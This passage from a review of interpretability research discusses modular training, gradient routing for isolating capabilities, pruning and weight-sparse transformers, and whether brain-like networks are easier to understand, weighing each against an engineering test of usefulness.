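*Seeing is Believing* (2023) got tidier results by placing neurons in an imaginary space and penalising long connections between them. Neurons that work together end up side by side, so a person can see the modules in a drawing. On toy problems, the drawings showed how a formula was built up from simpler ones. This is close to replacing a network with something simpler, although people had written the formulas to begin with. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). It also adds tools for finding the modules and working out what they do,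 and so combines intrinsic and post hoc methods as the survey recommended.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, make modules compete for inputs without changing the wiring. They divide a layer of an image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 modules. For each picture, only the module with the strongest activity stays on. One part of the training objective rewards a clear winner for each picture. Another rewards using all the modules about equally over many pictures, since otherwise one module could win every time. The objective for choosing modules doesn't use the pictures' labels.

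On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. This is much better evidence of specialisation than Golechha and colleagues found, though it comes from a small classifier. When all the modules were instead kept on during training, they also specialised but came to depend on one another, so an engineer could correctly identify the dog module but be unable to run it alone.

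Neither the competition experiment nor the work on wiring included a practical debugging task. A dog module might help an engineer guess which classes a network will confuse, but nobody compared such guesses with ones based on an ordinary list of the network's mistakes. Golechha and colleagues mention MONET, a 2024 language model design whose experts learn on their own to handle different kinds of input. It would be a natural candidate for that comparison.

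### Choosing where a capability goes

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) take a more direct approach by deciding in advance what each part of a network will learn. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. With gradient routing, the developer chooses which part of the network can learn from which examples, and blocks the training signal to the rest. The whole network still helps produce each answer. Cloud and colleagues think people don't need to understand a whole network, because controlling the few parts that matter for safety might be enough.

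Researchers first trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers, sending what it learned about 0 to 4 into one half of those numbers and what it learned about 5 to 9 into the other. A separate decoder that saw only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits, but produced nearly the same blur for all the others. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers tied the word "California" to one of the numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became tied to that number, though the researchers had not done this deliberately, and increasing the number could steer the model towards writing about California.

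Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". They suggest that once a part has learned something useful, it also helps with related examples, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption matters because developers rarely have complete labels for the material they want to isolate.

The researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to try to remove its ability to predict stories about forests. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data, and made it harder to restore. When all of them were labelled, the ability was hardest to restore if the stories had been left out.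 Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

The rival methods included a hard modular design, with one expert for forest stories and another for everything else. Deleting the forest expert removed the ability to write forest stories only if every forest story had been labelled, because the other expert learned from the unlabelled ones. Even separate weights don't confine a capability to one expert if both train on data for it.

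A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, gave a more mixed result. The researchers routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a block of neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted the blocks. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts chosen for their relevance to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion harmed the model's general performance at least as much as its performance on biology. To see how easily the knowledge came back, they then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and two of the biology texts. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The gap was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation. The difference is real, but it doesn't establish how much practical help with virology the model could still give.

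Gradient routing comes closer to the engineering criterion than the other methods here, because Cloud and colleagues used it to edit models and compared it with other ways of doing so. They also used it in a toy game to separate the part of a network that moved towards diamonds from the part that moved towards ghosts. With feedback on only 5 per cent of the squares that ended a game, the diamond part did about as well as rival methods did with six times as much feedback. They describe this setting as simplistic, and say that results in general depend heavily on which data a developer routes and where.

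As with EWC, the developer knows what a part is for without knowing how it works. That may be enough to delete a capability, but it is less help in finding a fault that nobody suspects. A developer who doesn't know that someone has trained a classifier to label images that contain a fork as "cicada" has no reason to route pictures of forks to a particular part of the network.

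## Do smaller or more brain-like networks reveal how they work?

An engineer has less to search in a network with fewer parts, even without knowing what fault to look for. This is why Casper links compression to interpretability. Removing the parts a network doesn't need should make its circuits simpler. His case for brain-like networks is less direct because it relies on adversarial robustness.

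### Neurons a network could do without

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) described two kinds of frivolous neuron. Removing a prunable neuron barely changes the network's output. A redundant neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other neurons in its layer, so adjusting those neurons' outgoing weights can make up for its removal.

Suppose two neurons have identical inputs and incoming weights, so they always have the same activity, a. They feed a neuron in the next layer through weights of 0.3 and 0.5, so it receives 0.3a + 0.5a = 0.8a. An engineer can merge the pair into one neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.8 without changing the output. If the pair isn't merged, a researcher who deletes only the first neuron to find out what it does sees the signal fall by only 0.3a, though the pair supplies 0.8a. If the next neuron responds the same way to any input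 of at least 0.25a, deleting either one has no effect on its response, and the researcher may conclude that neither matters.

Deleting a neuron can also exaggerate its importance. Casper and his co-authors constructed a case in which duplicate neurons have large outgoing weights of opposite sign. With weights of 50.4 and −49.6, for example, the pair still supplies 0.8a, but deleting the second neuron raises the signal to 50.4a. So even the deletion test Casper accepted in his dog example can give the wrong result when a neuron has duplicates.

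Prunable neurons cause a different mistake. A researcher might label a neuron a "fountain neuron" because it responds only to fountains, but if its outgoing weights are all zero, it never affects the network's answers.

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times it. In nearly every setting, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable neurons, redundant neurons or both. To test whether this made wide networks harder to interpret, they generated pictures that strongly excite individual neurons and measured how smooth the pictures were, assuming that smoother ones are easier to interpret. Narrow and wide networks differed, but the narrow ones were not consistently more interpretable, so Casper's own early test did not support the idea that smaller networks are easier to understand. However, smoothness is a crude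 proxy, of the kind he later criticised.

Casper also suggested that a network could use its frivolous neurons for new tasks. Räuker and colleagues cite PackNet, which adds tasks to a single network by pruning it repeatedly. This use conflicts with compression, because a neuron removed to simplify the network can't be used for a later task. It also requires knowing which parts of the network are spare, and elastic weight consolidation identified these incorrectly in the Breakout experiment.

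### What compression does to the neurons that remain

Compression can show researchers which parts of a network a task depends on, and interpretation can help engineers decide which parts to keep when compressing it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression*, scored each of the intermediate images that a classifier computes. An image scored highly if the weights applied to it were large and varied. They then merged similar weights, more aggressively where the score was low. This cut the arithmetic in a ResNet50 by a factor of 4.7, while its accuracy on ImageNet (counting the network as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses) fell by only 0.35 per cent. The scores rank the images by importance but don't show what any of them represents.

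The survey by Räuker and colleagues contains conflicting evidence on whether compression makes neurons easier to interpret. It reports that Li and colleagues found the remaining neurons more interpretable, but Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, found no such gain. They removed 20 per cent of a ResNet50's weights at a time and retrained the network after each round. They counted the neurons whose activity matched something people had labelled in a set of pictures, such as a colour, a texture or an object. The count held steady until about a sixth of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy, so the unneeded weights had apparently not been making the neurons harder to interpret.

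These results may be compatible, because Frankle and Bau removed individual weights and kept every neuron. They note that removing whole neurons might give different results. Fewer connections can also make it easier to trace how neurons affect one another, even if no single neuron becomes clearer. In a study by Wong and colleagues, which the survey cites, sparse connections combined with post hoc tools helped a person edit a model. Helping someone edit a model is closer to Casper's standard than counting labelled neurons.

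Some compression makes neurons harder to read. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active at a time. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. A typical neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the originals. One of the 1,024 mixed words for body parts with expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns.

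The more readable version was therefore the one with more neurons. Korznikov and colleagues measured readability by having an AI model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 50 per cent. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 67 per cent, so most of the gain came from limiting how many neurons were active.

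Performance fell only slightly. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015), where M is the width of the layers and K is the number of neurons active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets that increase. The models all had five layers and were trained only on simple stories, so the formula may not hold for larger ones.

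### Circuits that pruning invents

In part 5, Casper warned researchers who look for circuits by removing everything a task doesn't seem to need. He cited *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), in which Ramanujan and colleagues reported that networks with random weights contain subnetworks with "compelling accuracy". They found these subnetworks by choosing which weights to keep, without training any of them.

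In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) gave each connection in a network eight fixed random values and had an algorithm choose among them. This selection alone produced a network that classified 91 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

A random network can't recognise anything, so in these cases pruning or selection created the ability rather than uncovering it. Pruning a trained network could do the same, leaving a circuit that may do the task alone even if the full network does it some other way. Casper first wrote that such subnetworks should not be expected to generalise. When a reader asked why, he agreed that they might, and said his point was that a subnetwork's success in isolation doesn't establish what it does within the full network.

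### Training with almost no connections

Researchers at OpenAI have run the strongest test so far of whether networks with fewer connections are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections is unlikely to do many unrelated jobs.

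The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit but keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

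The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later layer carries that distinction to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing lists led to a more useful result. The model decides between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is one of the tasks Casper counts as useful. But to be competitive, the method would have to beat simply trying lists of different lengths.

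The team worked through only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The team also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists both problems as unsolved.

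In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the paper's first author, calls having to train a special model a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. Gao doesn't present the work mainly as a case for readable design. One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activity between them. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. This result is preliminary and comes from a four-layer model, but if the method scales, a readable network could serve as a post hoc tool for studying an ordinary one.

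### Whether the small circuits are real

Casper's warning applies to the circuits Gao and colleagues found, because they found them by pruning. Jacob Drori tested this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). Drori mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, then tried the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, though it needed about 30 parts, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

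Another of Drori's experiments shows how pruned circuits could lead an engineer to predict failures that the full model doesn't have. The model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", meaning Leo. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second. The full model was also right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of those sentences wrong.

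Drori blames the pruning method for this and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values, which may be more faithful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by leaving the model whole and deleting one weight at a time. An AI model examined the text where the deletion made the most difference and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25 per cent.

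About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably in a sparse model from Gao's team and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. This is good evidence, independent of pruned circuits, that sparse training makes individual weights more readable. But most of the weights still have no reliable description, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Deleting weights one at a time can also miss weights that have duplicates.

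Ordinary networks may need less modification to be interpretable than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features from sparse autoencoders. If researchers can trace useful circuits through those neurons, a sparse model must offer much more to justify using 100 times the computing power.

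### From brains to readable networks

Casper links brain-like networks to interpretability through robustness, on the grounds that brain-like networks are more robust and robust networks are more interpretable. For the first step, he cites a 2020 study by Dapello and colleagues. They gave image classifiers a fixed first stage that imitates the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. This stage consists of filters that respond to edges and simple patterns, with random noise like that of real neurons. The modified classifiers beat the ordinary ones by 18 per cent on a combined test of adversarial attacks and common kinds of image damage.

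The second step comes from part 9. An image classifier can rely on faint patterns that predict the right answer but look like noise to a person. An attacker can add such a pattern to a picture of a dog and make the network classify it as a cat. These patterns also make the network harder to study, because a picture generated to excite one of its neurons may look like noise too. Adversarial training makes faint patterns less useful, which pushes the network towards features that people can see, such as ears and snouts.

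Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained classifiers produce clearer pictures of what their neurons respond to, and that several methods for making networks more interpretable also make them more robust. Casper concluded that people may never fully understand a network that isn't robust. This explanation assumes that adversarial examples exploit real features of the data, but he rated the association between robustness and interpretability as inconclusive evidence that they do.

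Even if both steps are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. If brain-likeness and readability each had a correlation of 0.6 with robustness, their correlation with each other could still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. The classifiers in the 2020 study show how a network can become more brain-like and robust without becoming much easier to read. Their first stage is easy to describe because neuroscientists wrote down its formula, but the later layers are ordinary trained ones. The added noise may help against attacks without making anything clearer to a person.

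Some properties of brains should make a network harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues cite a 1987 estimate by Glassman that at least half the neurons in the human brain are what Casper and colleagues define as "frivolous". Casper treats this as a link to compression, but redundant neurons also mislead researchers who delete them one at a time.

Brain-like wiring also has mixed effects. Salatiello reviews studies in which artificial networks biased towards short connections, which save energy in a brain, became modular and forgot less. In one study, the neurons also developed the "mixed selectivity" found in brains, where a single neuron responds to a combination of different things. Interpretability researchers usually regard mixed selectivity as an obstacle.

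Brains are also hard to interpret, and limited access is only part of the reason. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. They could record every signal and repeat any experiment, and engineers already knew how the chip worked. When they removed transistors one at a time, some were essential to Donkey Kong but not to the other two games they tried. Each of these transistors carries out a small step of general-purpose computing that the other games happened not to need, so it would be wrong to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Even with complete access to a highly modular chip, the methods failed to reveal how it processes information.
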